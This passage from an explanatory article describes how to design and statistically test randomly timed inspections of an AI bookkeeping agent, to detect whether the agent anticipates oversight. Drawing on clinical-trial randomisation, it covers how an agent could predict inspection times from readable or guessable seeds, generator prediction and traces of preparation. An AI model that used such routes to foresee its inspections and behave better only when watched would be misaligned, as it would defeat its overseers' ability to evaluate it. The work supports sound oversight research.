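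The evaluator can prevent short gaps by ruling out inspections in the first five steps of a run and in the five steps after each inspection, and applying the 2% chance everywhere else. An agent may learn that those steps are safe, which would matter if the inspections were also meant to deter carelessness. This does not harm the test as long as the evaluator leaves the safe steps out of the comparison, since they are not at-risk steps. Alternatively, the evaluator can keep the 2% chance throughout and analyse only steps that come more than five steps after the start or the last inspection. This rule must apply to inspected and uninspected steps alike, because dropping only the inspections that came too soon would bring back the kind of selection that makes an honest agent look suspicious.

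### Choosing the rate

A higher hazard gives more inspections for the same amount of work by the agent, but it shortens runs and wastes more inspections on the opening steps. In the following figures, each run ends at the first inspection or at step 200, and the window is five steps. An inspection is usable if it has five full steps before it.

| Hazard per step | Average run length in steps | Runs with no inspection | Runs with an inspection in the first five steps | Usable inspections per 10,000 steps |
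| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 127 | 36.7% | 2.5% | 48 |
| 1% | 87 | 13.4% | 4.9% | 94 |
| 2% | 49 | 1.8% | 9.6% | 180 |
| 5% | 20 | under 0.01% | 22.6% | 387 |
| 10% | 10 | under 0.01% | 41.0% | 590 |

A 10% rate does best in the last column, but the average run would last only ten steps. The evaluator would then learn almost nothing about how the agent behaves many steps into a job, when it has had more time to come across a leaked file or notice a slow ledger. An agent that knows the rate may also become so careful that even a large leak could barely make it more careful. For example, if it has an independent 50% chance of rechecking at each step, about 97% of all five-step stretches already contain a recheck.

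One practical way to choose p is to limit the two kinds of waste. If the evaluator wants at most 5% of runs to reach the cap without an inspection, then (1 − p)^200 must be at most 0.05, so p must be at least 1.5%. If the evaluator wants at most 10% of runs to have an inspection in the first five steps, then 1 − (1 − p)^5 must be at most 0.10, so p must be at most about 2.1%. The 2% rule satisfies both limits.

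These calculations should use the length that runs reach, which may be well short of the cap. If the agent usually finishes its books by step 60, a 2% hazard leaves about 30% of runs without an inspection. Cutting that to 5% takes a hazard of about 4.9%, which puts an inspection in the first five steps of 22% of runs. No rate satisfies both limits for jobs that short, so the evaluator has to give the agent longer jobs, use a shorter window or do more runs.

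## Generating the times and keeping them from the agent

Under the 2% rule, every step looks alike to the agent only if the agent can neither work out the draw nor look it up. Clinical trials face the same two problems, and *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, treats them as separate tasks. Researchers first generate an unpredictable sequence of treatments, so that nobody can infer the next assignment from past ones. They then hide the sequence from the people who enrol patients, which is called allocation concealment.

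A well-hidden sequence can still be guessable. Many clinical trials assign patients in blocks to keep the groups equal in size, for example two patients on treatment A and two on treatment B in every four. A doctor who knows the block size and has seen A, A and B knows that the next patient will get B. Similarly, an agent that knows the audit quota for a period and counts the audits so far can sometimes predict the rest.

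### When doctors know the next assignment

A doctor who believes in a new drug and learns that the next patient will receive it might enrol a fairly healthy patient and hold a frail one back for the placebo. The groups would then differ before treatment began, much as a leak would change an agent's behaviour before an inspection began.

Chalmers, Celano and colleagues (1983), in *Bias in treatment assignment in controlled clinical trials*, looked for such differences in 145 papers on heart attack treatments. At least one characteristic that affects a patient's prospects was unevenly spread between the groups in 14.0% of the studies with concealed randomisation, 26.7% of those where doctors may have known the assignments, and 58.1% of those that did not randomise. The 14.0% may be mostly luck, because a study that compares three unrelated characteristics at the usual 5% threshold has a 14%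 chance of at least one false alarm.

*Empirical evidence of bias* (Schulz, Chalmers and colleagues, 1995) measured how concealment affected the results of 250 trials from 33 meta-analyses (studies that pool several trials of the same question), all in pregnancy and childbirth. Inadequately concealed trials exaggerated odds ratios by 41%, and trials with unclear concealment by 30%. An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups. If a treatment really multiplied the odds of infection by 0.80, a 41% exaggeration would make that figure look like 0.47.

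Later estimates are much smaller. Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024), including Schulz, pooled the research on this question in *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*. They estimated that inadequate concealment exaggerates effects by 8% (95% confidence interval 3% to 12%). With that exaggeration, the treatment in the example would appear to multiply the odds by 0.74.

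It is also unclear which trials are most vulnerable. *Influence of reported study design characteristics on intervention effect estimates* (2012), an analysis of 1,973 trials, found the bias mainly in trials whose outcome was a matter of judgement. In *A new large-scale meta-epidemiological study on bias in randomized trials* (2015), Savovic, Turner and colleagues did not consistently see that pattern in 2,815 trials. Poorly concealed trials may also have other faults that account for some of the difference.

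These percentages don't carry over to AI agents, since they measure how doctors' foreknowledge distorts medical results. How doctors obtained the sequences is more instructive. *Subverting Randomization in Controlled Trials* (Schulz, 1995) describes anonymous accounts from more than 20 workshops for doctors. At each one, more than half of the participants reported at least one case of someone deciphering a sequence. Some people read the sequence off a bulletin board. Others held envelopes up to a light, felt their weight, or phoned the central office and obtained the next few assignments all at once. One physician searched the files in the lead investigator's office.

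Hardly anyone in these stories needed to predict a random number, because the sequence was already written down somewhere. An evaluator of AI agents should probably worry most about the agent finding a written record of the times, although common random number generators also have weaknesses.

### Generators and seeds

Computer programs usually get random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a fixed procedure that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence. A true random number generator instead measures something physical, such as electrical noise.

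One of the simplest procedures is the linear congruential generator, which computes each number from the previous one:

x(t+1) = (a × x(t) + c) mod m

Here "mod m" means the remainder after division by m. With a = 5, c = 3, m = 16 and a seed of 7, the sequence is 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, and then 7 again. Every number from 0 to 15 appears once. Odd and even numbers alternate, and every fourth number is divisible by 4, although the order looks jumbled. An evaluator who inspected the agent whenever the number was divisible by 4, hoping for a one-in-four chance at each step, would inspect it at every fourth step.

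Practical generators use a much larger m, but when m is a power of two, the last binary digits still repeat quickly. Permuted congruential generators (PCGs) hide this repetition by scrambling the digits and discarding some before each output. NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, uses a PCG with m = 2^128 by default.

To draw an inspection step under the 2% rule, a program can scale the generator's output to a number u between 0 and 1, compute ln(1 − u) / ln(0.98) and round up. If u is 0.717, the inspection comes at step 63.

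### Predicting the generator

Transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models, can learn to predict some generators. In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained them on sequences from linear congruential generators and tested them on sequences with new values of the multiplier a and increment c. When the modulus m was the same in training and testing, the networks succeeded with m up to 2^32. The researchers also analyzed a small network and found that it copied repeating digits from a power-of-two number of places back in the sequence.

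Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained networks of up to about 50 million parameters on up to 5 billion numbers from PCGs with m between 2^14 and 2^22. The number of earlier outputs a network needed to predict the next one with 90% accuracy was about half the square root of m, or 128 for m = 2^16 and 1,024 for m = 2^22. If the rule held for NumPy's default generator, a network would need about 9 × 10^18 outputs, far more than any agent will see.

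The rule may not hold across the large gap between 2^22 and 2^128. Training was already difficult by 2^20, where networks that started from scratch stayed stuck until the researchers either transferred what other networks had learned from smaller generators or mixed in data from those generators. These networks were also trained specifically to predict generator outputs. A bookkeeping agent has had no such training, and it sees only whether an inspection happened, which reveals much less than the number behind the decision. However, hiding most of each number doesn't always prevent prediction. When a linear congruential generator with m = 2^16 revealed only one binary digit per output, a network could still predict that digit with 95% accuracy by the 256th output.

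The figure of 9 × 10^18 is not a safety margin, because conventional code-breaking needs far less data. Bouillaguet, Martinez and Sauvage (2020), in *Practical seed-recovery for the PCG Pseudo-Random Number Generator*, recovered the seed of NumPy's default generator from 64 numbers (512 bytes) of output. The calculation takes at most 20,000 processor-hours, or 20 hours on a thousand processors. It requires the full numbers and the generator's public constants.

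A cryptographically secure generator is a better choice. It is designed so that no feasible calculation can predict the next output noticeably better than chance, even from all the earlier outputs. This security depends on assumptions about which calculations are hard, and Tao and Barkeshli leave open whether transformers could make progress in predicting such a generator. Every major operating system includes one, so using it takes the evaluator almost no effort. The seed must also be unpredictable. Li and Zeng (2025), in *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation*, note that for cryptographic security it must come from a true random source.

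A readable or reused seed is a much more immediate risk than a transformer that learns to predict the generator's output. Programmers often fix the seed so that they can repeat an experiment exactly. If a configuration file sets the seed to 42 and the agent can open the file, the agent can run the same generator and learn that the inspection comes at step 63, however good the generator is. If the evaluator uses that seed for every run, the inspection always comes at step 63, and an agent that keeps notes between runs can learn this without opening the file.

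Some seeds are easy to guess. Suppose a program seeds its generator once, from the clock in whole seconds, and uses it to schedule all of a day's inspections. An agent that knows the program and the day has only 86,400 seeds to try. If it remembers that the first inspection came at step 63, it can discard all but about 490 of them, since a wrong seed has only a 0.57% chance of producing that step. Three remembered inspections would usually leave only the correct seed, and the agent could then compute the times of all the day's later inspections.

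### When to make the draw

The evaluator can randomly draw the inspection step before the run, a few steps before the inspection, or at the inspection step itself. Drawing it earlier gives the agent more time to find out when the inspection will happen.

If the evaluator draws the times before the run, the schedule has to be stored somewhere for the whole run, and backups and debugging logs may hold further copies. The trial whose sequence was posted on a bulletin board had the same problem. The advantage of drawing early is that the evaluator has an inspection step on record even for runs that finish early.

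Some events need preparation, such as a human inspector logging in or a program building a new price list, so the evaluator must make the draw some steps ahead. The interval between the draw and the event is the lead time. If the inspection software takes three steps to load, a draw at step 60 leads to an inspection at step 63. The inspection time then has to stay secret for only three steps, but the preparations happen during those steps, and an agent that notices them knows that the inspection is close.

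When the program draws at each step, it waits until the agent has finished the step, picks a random number between 0 and 1, and inspects immediately if the number is below 0.02. The hazard is 2% at every step, as with a schedule drawn in advance. But the program doesn't decide to inspect at step 63 until the agent has finished that step, so there is no inspection time for the agent to find beforehand.

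This works only if the agent doesn't act between the draw and the inspection. Otherwise, a draw at the start of step 63, for example, would leave a short lead time. The inspection must also need no preparation, which the evaluator can arrange by keeping the software loaded throughout every run.

The number must also be new. A pseudorandom generator's internal state determines all its future outputs, so an agent that can read that state can predict the draws as if it were reading a stored schedule. In practice, using a secure generator on a machine the agent cannot reach avoids this.

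If the evaluator makes a fresh draw at each step, a run that finishes before an inspection comes up has no inspection step on record. Continuing to draw after the agent has finished, until an inspection comes up, would add nothing to the test because no information about those draws could have reached the agent.

### Letting outsiders check the draw

With a fresh draw, outsiders have only the evaluator's word that the timing was random. A company whose agent appeared to foresee inspections could object that the evaluator had inspected whenever the agent was rechecking its ledger. To address this kind of doubt in clinical trials, Schulz recommends putting carbon paper inside each sealed envelope, so that writing the patient's name on the outside also marks the assignment inside before anyone opens it.

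A computer can do something similar with a commitment, a published value that fixes a choice without revealing it. Commitments rely on a hash function, which turns any input into a short string of fixed length. Anyone can compute the hash of a given input, but there is no known feasible way to work back from a good hash to the input, or to find two inputs with the same hash. The evaluator can use one as follows:

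1. Before the first run, the evaluator generates a secret key K of 256 random binary digits and publishes its hash.
2. After step t of run r, a program computes F(K, r, t), where F is a keyed hash, a function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key.
3. The program scales the result to a number between 0 and 1 and orders an inspection if it is below 0.02.
4. After the last run, the evaluator publishes K.
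5. Anyone can then check that K matches the published hash and recompute every draw.

Suppose the result for step 63 of run 8 is 0.0131. This is below 0.02, so the agent faces an inspection there. Once K is public, a sceptic can recompute that result and confirm that every earlier step in the run gave at least 0.02. The evaluator can't substitute a more convenient key afterwards, because the new key would need the same hash. Including the run number gives each run its own draws, so the agent can't learn the schedule from notes on earlier runs. K also shows when the inspection would have come in runs that ended before it.

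Like a stored schedule, however, K lets anyone who obtains it work out every inspection time in advance. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* advises trials to have different people generate the allocation sequence and enrol patients or, if that isn't possible, to lock the sequence away even from the person who generated it. An evaluator can follow this advice by keeping K on a separate machine that reveals only whether to inspect now, and by denying staff who deal with the agent access to that machine.

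Committing to the inspection step directly is simpler, but the evaluator then has to prevent guessing. If the published value is the hash of "63", the agent can hash "none" and every number from 1 to 200 and see which result matches. Those 201 guesses take well under a second. The evaluator should therefore publish the hash of the step combined with a nonce, a random string used only once, and keep the nonce secret until the end. With a 256-bit nonce, the agent would face about 10^77 possibilities for each candidate step. K needs no nonce because it is already a long random string.

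Even with K, the evaluator could cheat by generating many keys, computing the schedule each one produces, and committing to the one they prefer. About one key in fifty schedules an inspection at any given step, so finding a suitable key would take almost no time.

### Public randomness beacons

A randomness beacon, a service that publishes random numbers at regular intervals, can prevent this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs one. According to NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, it releases 512 random bits about once a minute, with a time stamp and a digital signature. A chain of hashes links each release to the earlier ones, so the operator cannot change past releases undetected. The project's aims include stopping auditors from biasing a selection and the people they audit from knowing it in advance.

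An evaluator could publish the hash of K on Monday morning and announce that the draws will also depend on the beacon's value at noon. After noon, the program feeds that value into the keyed hash along with K, the run number and the step number. The evaluator cannot choose K to produce a convenient schedule, because the noon value is still unknown when the hash is published. The agent can read the noon value, but it would also need K to compute the schedule.

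A beacon is evidence that nobody could have used a number before a certain time, but it cannot replace the key, because its values are public. If the schedule depended only on the noon value, any agent with internet access could work it out at 12:01. On its page for the beacon's first version, NIST warned against using the values as secret cryptographic keys.

Even that evidence depends partly on trusting the operator. Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues (2019) explain in *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* that outsiders can check the signatures and the chain, but not whether the clock is accurate or whether the numbers come from a proper combination of generators. A dishonest operator might compute values ahead of time. The design limits how far ahead by providing for unpredictable outside values to be added to the chain. It also lets users combine several beacons, which gives a good random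 number as long as at least one operator is honest. In drand, a distributed beacon, a group of participants jointly produces each value. To cheat in a test of a bookkeeping agent, the evaluator would have to collude with the beacon's operator, which seems unlikely.

A beacon could also supply a new draw after each step. The evaluator would pause the agent, wait for the beacon's next value, and inspect if that value fell in the lowest 2% of the possible range. Each draw would be fresh, outsiders could check it, and the evaluator would have no key to guard. But each step could take up to a minute longer, and outsiders would need a reliable log of when each step ended, since an evaluator could otherwise pick a minute whose value gave the preferred result. The agent would also have to stay paused until any inspection began, because it could read the value too.

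### Traces of preparation

Even if the draw stays secret, the agent may notice what people and programs do because of it. Inspection software may change the ledger's last-access time by opening it, or leave a copy in a shared folder. The scheduling program may write to a log, and loading the inspection software may slow the agent's tools. Staff may arrange the inspection by email, in an inbox that the agent sorts. Such traces can reveal an inspection without mentioning it, just as the weight of an envelope could reveal a treatment.

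Memory shared between runs makes such traces more useful to the agent. The first time the ledger slows down three steps before an inspection, the delay means nothing to the agent. But if it notes that the ledger was slow just before the inspectors came, it can look for that warning sign in the next run. The evaluator can prevent this by clearing the notes between runs, but would then be testing an agent with less memory than it might have in ordinary use.

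The evaluator can remove many traces by doing the same work whether or not an inspection is coming. For example, the software can copy the ledger after every step. The evaluator can also wait until an inspection has started to tell staff its time, so they can't write about it beforehand.

### Sham events

Some preparations can't be hidden from the agent and are impractical to repeat at every step. For example, if a human inspector has to log in to the accounting system, the agent may see the login. The evaluator can then add sham events by making the same preparations at random times with no event following.

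Without sham preparations, an agent that sees the inspector log in knows an inspection will follow. With four shams for every inspection, a login means only a 20% chance of one. In general, k shams per event reduce the chance to 1/(1 + k). To keep the overall hazard at 2% per step, the evaluator can start preparations with a probability of 10% at each step and follow one in five with an inspection.

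| Shams per inspection | Chance that visible preparations lead to an inspection | Chance that preparations start at a given step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 2% |
| 1 | 50% | 4% |
| 4 | 20% | 10% |
| 9 | 10% | 20% |
| 49 | 2% | 100% |

Shams make preparations less informative. But even with four shams per inspection, the chance of an inspection after a login is 20%, ten times the usual 2%, so an agent that sees a login has good reason to recheck its ledger. Preparations become uninformative only at 49 shams per inspection, when they start at every step. Each sham also takes up the inspector's time, and at four per inspection the average run contains about four.

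The evaluator should wait until the preparations are complete before deciding whether an inspection will follow. For example, one random draw at step 60 might send the inspector to log in, and a second at the end of step 63 might trigger an inspection with 20% probability. Until the second draw, the inspector does not know whether an inspection will follow, so nothing they do can reveal it. If the inspector knew from step 60, small differences in their behaviour might tip off the agent, as questioners' posture tipped off the horse Clever Hans.

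When a test includes shams, the evaluator should compare the agent's behaviour before inspections with its behaviour at the same point before shams, when it has seen the same preparations. Ordinary steps are a poor comparison because an agent that rechecks its ledger after every login will do so more often before inspections, even if it cannot tell an inspection from a sham.

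## Measuring a shift before the event

Comparing what an agent does just before inspections with what it does earlier in the same runs can falsely suggest anticipation if the agent's behaviour drifts as a run goes on. Suppose no cues leak, but the bookkeeping agent rechecks its ledger more often as the ledger gets messier, with the share of steps rising steadily from 5% at the start of a run to 25% by step 200. Under the 2% rule, it will recheck at about 5.5% of the first ten steps and about 10% of the last five steps before an inspection. The rate almost doubles only because those last five steps come later in the run.

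### How behaviour drifts during a run

Real agents' behavior changes a good deal over a run. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) found that OpenHands, a coding agent, spent half of the first fifth of its runs exploring and searching the code. In the last fifth, 75% of its actions were writing fixes, reproducing bugs and running tests.

In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the code after every step of coding agents' runs and later tested each version to find when the code first became correct. In their main experiments, 35% to 60% of the steps in the median successful run came after that point, depending on the model and benchmark. Checking, such as running tests, made up 48% to 63% of those extra steps. An evaluator who compared the ends of these runs with their beginnings would have found a large rise in checking, even though no inspection was coming.

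Epidemiologists know this problem from the case-crossover design, which compares a patient's exposure to a drug just before an event such as a heart attack with the same patient's exposure at an earlier time. *Optimising the case-crossover design for use in shared exposure settings* explains that bias arises when some dates are more likely to serve as the pre-event date than as the comparison date, and exposure has a trend over the same period. Without a trend there is no bias. *Self-controlled designs in pharmacoepidemiology involving electronic healthcare databases*, a systematic review, found three case-crossover studies that reported a trend in exposure but did not adjust for it.

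One correction is the case-time-control design, which *Core Concepts* describes. Researchers pair each patient with someone who did not have the event, assign that person the patient's event date, and compare the period just before that date with an earlier period for both people. For the drifting agent, the inspected runs give an odds ratio of about 1.9 (10% against 5.5%), and so do runs that continue past the same steps without an inspection. Dividing one ratio by the other gives 1, the correct answer. In medicine, this works only if the trend is the same in both groups, which it may not be if the patients were getting sicker. With a secret random draw, the trend has to be the same unless something leaks.

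### Comparing runs at the same step

A simpler method is to compare runs at the same step and skip the earlier period. At step 35, the evaluator can compare the runs that face an inspection there with the runs that reached step 35 but face none there. *Target Trial Emulation in Observational Research* recommends a similar rule, called risk-set sampling, for comparing patients who start a drug with those who don't. Each patient who starts at time t gets a match who was still eligible to start then. The drifting agent rechecks at about 7% of steps around step 20 and 20% around step 150, but both groups of runs have the same rate at either point.

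For ordinary logs, matching on the step would not be enough, because tasks also differ in difficulty. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. Earlier studies had reported that failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones, but hard tasks produce both long runs and failures. When the paper compared runs on the same task, the relationship reversed. An evaluator who schedules inspections at random does not have to match on difficulty, since at any given step a hard ledger is as likely to face an inspection as an easy one.

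Too few inspections happen at any one step to reveal much. Out of 200 runs, about 100 reach step 35, and about two of those are inspected there. The evaluator therefore has to combine the evidence from all the steps.

The logrank test does this in clinical trials. As ter Schure, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Safe Logrank Test*, it calculates, for each death, the share of people still at risk who were in the treatment group. If 40 of 100 were, the expected number of treatment-group deaths at that moment is 0.4, and the observed number is either 0 or 1. The test subtracts the expected number from the observed one and adds up the differences across all deaths. It has to estimate the expected number from the group sizes because nobody knows a patient's true chance of dying that day. An evaluator who set the hazard knows the exact chance of an inspection, so the calculation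 is easier.

### The test statistic

At each at-risk step, three numbers matter:

- D is 1 if the inspection happens at this step and 0 if it doesn't.
- p is the hazard, which is 0.02 under the 2% rule.
- X describes the agent's behaviour before this step. Here, X is 1 if the agent rechecked its ledger at the step just before and 0 otherwise, but it could be any number recorded in time, such as a count of rechecks.

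The test statistic S is the sum of X(D − p) over all at-risk steps in all runs. A recheck followed by an inspection adds 0.98 to S, and a recheck followed by an ordinary step subtracts 0.02. Steps that do not follow a recheck add nothing. Without a leak, an average of 49 rechecks are followed by an ordinary step for every one followed by an inspection. Because 49 × 0.02 = 0.98, S then averages zero.

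To show this for any agent, take a step with history H. The history includes X, so

E[X(D − p) | H] = X × (P(D = 1 | H) − p) = 0

where E means "expected value". The second equality is the null hypothesis again: the agent's record is no help in predicting the inspection. Because each step has an expected value of zero on its own, a drift over the run cannot build up into a false signal. Neither can any other habit, such as checking at month-end or every tenth step.

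For the variance, (D − p)² equals (1 − p)² with probability p and p² with probability 1 − p, which averages p(1 − p). A step with behaviour X therefore contributes X²p(1 − p). Rechecks may come in clusters, and this would spoil many statistical tests, because they assume that observations are independent. Here it does no harm. Whatever happened at earlier steps, the next product still has an expected value of zero, so the products are uncorrelated even though the rechecks are not. The variance of S can be estimated by

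V = p(1 − p) × (sum of X²)

and z = S / √V has roughly a standard normal distribution in a large sample. A running total like S, whose expected change is always zero, is called a martingale. *Time series experiments and causal estimands* (2017) uses the same property to justify a normal approximation for experiments that randomise one unit over and over, with trading as the application.

If the hazard changes from step to step, each step uses its own p:

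```
S = 0
V = 0
for each run:
    for each at-risk step t:
        x = behaviour recorded before step t
        p = hazard at step t
        d = 1 if the event happens at step t, otherwise 0
        S = S + x * (d - p)
        V = V + x * x * p * (1 - p)
z = S / sqrt(V)
```

With a uniform draw over 100 steps, an inspection that follows a recheck adds 0.99 at step 1 and 0.90 at step 91, where the hazard is 10%. At step 100 the inspection is certain, so D and p are both 1 and the step adds nothing. If the inspection always comes at step 50, the hazard at every step is either 0 or 1, and S is zero whatever the agent does. In a test with sham events, the evaluator can include only moments when the preparations are complete and set p to the chance that an inspection follows, for example 20%.

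Researchers who develop health apps already use a similar calculation. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) describes the HeartSteps trial, in which a phone app decided at random, five times a day for 42 days, whether to suggest some activity. The chance of a suggestion was 60%, except when one would be unsafe, such as when the person was driving. The analysis leaves those moments out, just as the inspection test leaves out steps that are not at risk, and weights the others by whether a suggestion came (1 or 0) minus the probability that it would. Qian and colleagues measure behaviour after the random choice (steps walked in the next 30 minutes) to find out what the choice caused. The inspection test measures behaviour before the choice, which should not differ unless a cue has leaked.

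### A worked example

Suppose a little over 200 runs of the bookkeeping agent produce 10,000 at-risk steps and 200 inspections:

| | Inspection | No inspection | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step follows a recheck | 38 | 962 | 1,000 |
| Step does not follow a recheck | 162 | 8,838 | 9,000 |

At a 2% hazard, the 1,000 steps after rechecks should contain about 20 inspections, but they contain 38. S is 38 × 0.98 − 962 × 0.02 = 18 and V is 0.0196 × 1,000 = 19.6, so z = S/√V is about 4.1.

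Under the normal approximation, chance would produce a value this high about once in 42,000 tests. This understates the probability, because counts of rare events have a longer upper tail than the normal distribution. The binomial distribution suits these counts better and puts the chance of 38 or more inspections in 1,000 steps at about 1 in 5,400. Either figure is strong evidence that something is wrong, but the binomial one is safer to report.

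The test is more robust if the evaluator subtracts the agent's usual recheck rate, c, from X and adds up (X − c)(D − p). Suppose a bug makes the software inspect at 2.5% of steps instead of 2%. Without the subtraction, the 1,000 steps after rechecks will contain about 25 inspections even if there is no leak, which raises z by more than 1. With the subtraction, the extra inspections after rechecks still count as evidence of a leak, but those at other steps count equally against it. The expected value without a leak is still zero, provided that c comes from earlier data.

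Subtracting c also removes noise. With c = 0.1, z rises only from 4.1 to 4.3 in the example, but the gain is larger when the behaviour is more common. If X records whether the agent rechecked in the last five steps, it is 1 about 41% of the time, and subtracting 0.41 reduces the standard deviation of S from 9.0 to 6.9. The evaluator could instead subtract a separate prediction for each step, based on the time elapsed and the state of the ledger. Qian and colleagues note that in their method, also, a better model of ordinary behaviour can make the estimate more precise, but a bad one does not make it wrong.

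### An objection from clinical trials

Statisticians might object that this is a test of covariate balance, which checks whether the groups in a randomised trial differed before treatment. Many of them advise against such tests. If the randomisation was sound, any difference arose by chance, so testing whether it did seems pointless. *A randomization-based theory for preliminary testing of covariate balance in controlled trials* (2023) cites a review of the arguments in medicine and political science, which concluded that researchers should not run these tests unless something has compromised the data, such as faulty randomisation or different dropout rates.

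The exception applies to the evaluator of an AI agent, who is looking for faulty randomisation. The advice is aimed at researchers who use the test to decide how to analyse a treatment's effect, which the evaluator is not estimating. It is still relevant to reading a single positive result. When the randomisation is sound, one test in twenty will give a false alarm at the 5% level, so an evaluator with good reason to trust the secrecy of the draw should want stronger evidence than one positive result at that level.

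### How many inspections the test needs

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, asks evaluators to explain how they chose the number of runs and what size of effect they could have detected. For this test, it is natural to express the effect as the share of inspections that leak. Suppose a leak reaches the agent before some share L of inspections and always makes it recheck at the step just before. If it ordinarily rechecks at one step in ten, the share of inspections that follow a recheck becomes

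0.1 + 0.9 × L

With 200 inspections and L = 7%, about 33 inspections follow rechecks instead of 20. A one-sided test at the 5% level raises the alarm once S passes 1.645 standard deviations, or about 7.3, which takes about 28 inspections after rechecks. Because the count varies by chance, the test will raise the alarm about 80% of the time, which is the usual target for power. So about 200 inspections, or 10,000 steps of work, are enough to detect a leak that affects 6% to 7% of inspections.

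Detecting a leak half as common takes about four times as many inspections, so 800 are enough to detect a leak that affects about 3% of them. With only 50, the leak has to affect about 15% or more. These figures also assume that every leaked warning leads to a recheck. If the agent ignores half of its warnings, the leak must be about twice as common for the test to detect it as reliably.

The test is also less sensitive when the agent often shows the measured behaviour anyway. If it rechecks at every second step, the smallest leak that 200 inspections can detect is about 18%. A behaviour that is rare in ordinary steps, such as writing a summary of all work so far, can therefore reveal a smaller leak than a common one, if a warning would prompt it.

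### Testing while the data come in

The z-score test is valid only if the evaluator decides in advance how much data to collect. Because runs cost money, an evaluator may want to check the results each day and stop once they seem clear. But an evaluator who keeps collecting data until z exceeds 1.645 will eventually report a leak even when there is none, because chance variation will at some point push z past that threshold.

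A betting test avoids this. Imagine a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets that inspections follow rechecks, at odds that are fair if nothing leaks. After each at-risk step, the stake is multiplied by

1 + X(D − p)

Under the 2% rule, an inspection after a recheck multiplies the stake by 1.98, and an ordinary step after a recheck multiplies it by 0.98. The gambler doesn't bet at other steps. The game is fair because 0.02 × 1.98 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 1, so without a leak the expected stake stays at 1 however long the gambler plays.

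The evaluator declares a leak or a fault when the stake reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. For α = 5%, the threshold is 20. This rule relies on Ville's inequality, which states that in a fair game the chance of the stake ever reaching 1/α is at most α. If the chance of reaching 20 were more than 5%, a gambler who planned to quit there would leave with more than 20 × 0.05 = 1 on average, which a fair game does not allow. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026), which applies betting to models of nerve-cell activity, explains the theorem in plain terms.

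In the worked example, the stake ends at 1.98³⁸ × 0.98⁹⁶², or about 680, far above the threshold. If there had been the expected 20 inspections after rechecks, the stake would have shrunk to about 0.002.

The guarantee holds for any stopping rule that depends only on what has already happened. The evaluator can check the stake after every step and stop when it reaches 20 or when the budget runs out. If the stake is 5 after the planned runs, the evaluator can add more runs and continue from 5. The guarantee also doesn't rely on a normal approximation, which helps when there are few inspections.

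This freedom makes the test somewhat less sensitive. After 1,000 steps that follow rechecks, the z-score passes its 5% threshold if there have been 28 inspections, but the stake stands at 20 only if there have been 33. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) describes the same tradeoff in a betting version of the logrank test, which loses some power at any fixed time but lets a trial run past its planned end. An evaluator who has a fixed budget and doesn't want to look early does better with the z-score.

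Evaluators have used tests of this kind on language models. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) feeds the same prompts to two versions of a model, bets on differences between their answers, and reports a change in behaviour when the stake reaches 1/α. The theory closest to the inspection problem is in *Anytime-Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (Grünwald, Henzi and Lardy, 2022), which tests whether two variables are related after allowing for a third, when the tester knows how one of them is distributed. That knowledge is usually hard to obtain, but whoever sets the hazard of an inspection already has it.

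### Placing the bet before the draw

Each bet must be fixed before the gambler sees the outcome. Suppose nothing leaks and 20 inspections follow rechecks, as expected. A gambler who saw the outcomes first would bet only at those 20 steps and turn a stake of 1 into about 860,000.

No evaluator would do that openly, but it can happen in less obvious ways. Wrong timestamps in the log can make X include some of the agent's reaction to the inspection. The evaluator may also notice several rechecks six steps before inspections and lengthen the window from five steps to six. In both cases X depends on D, so the game is no longer fair.

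The bet may depend on the past, however. Multiplying the stake by 1 + bX(D − p) allows the size of the bet, b, to vary. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) lets b change from round to round, provided that it depends only on earlier rounds and stays small enough to keep the stake from going negative. At a 2% hazard, b can be at most 1/0.02 = 50.

Bets near that limit are far too risky. At b = 50, the first recheck that is not followed by an inspection reduces the stake to zero. Even b = 5 would have reduced the stake in the worked example to almost nothing, despite the strong evidence of a leak, because each of the 962 ordinary steps after rechecks would have cut it by a tenth. A bet of b = 1 suits a leak that roughly doubles the hazard after rechecks, from 2% to 4%. If the leak raised the hazard only to 2.5%, that bet would shrink the stake in the long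 run, and the test would need a smaller one.

An evaluator who doesn't know how large a leak to expect can split the stake across several values of b. In the example, with a quarter on each of b = 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, the four parts would have grown to about 33, 241, 680 and 7 times their starting size. The total would have grown to about 240 times the starting stake, well above 20. The evaluator can also put part of the stake on a negative b, which wins if the agent rechecks less before events. This may be useful for shutdowns, because an agent that foresees one might skip its checks in a rush to finish.

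### Choosing the behaviour and the window

The right pre-event window depends on how a warning would reach the agent. The one-step window in the worked example works well if the agent rechecks immediately before the inspection. But a slow ledger might prompt a single recheck at any of the last five steps, and a one-step window would catch only a fifth of those rechecks. With 200 inspections, the test would then detect the leak only if it affected about a third of inspections. A five-step window catches all the prompted rechecks but also picks up more ordinary ones. After subtracting the usual recheck rate of 41%, it can detect a leak that affects about 15% of inspections. If the lead time is three steps and the worry is that the agent notices the preparations, a three-step window is the natural choice.

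The evaluator should settle such questions with pilot runs and exclude those runs from the test. Choosing the window with the largest z and reporting only that result is another way of making a prediction after seeing the outcome.

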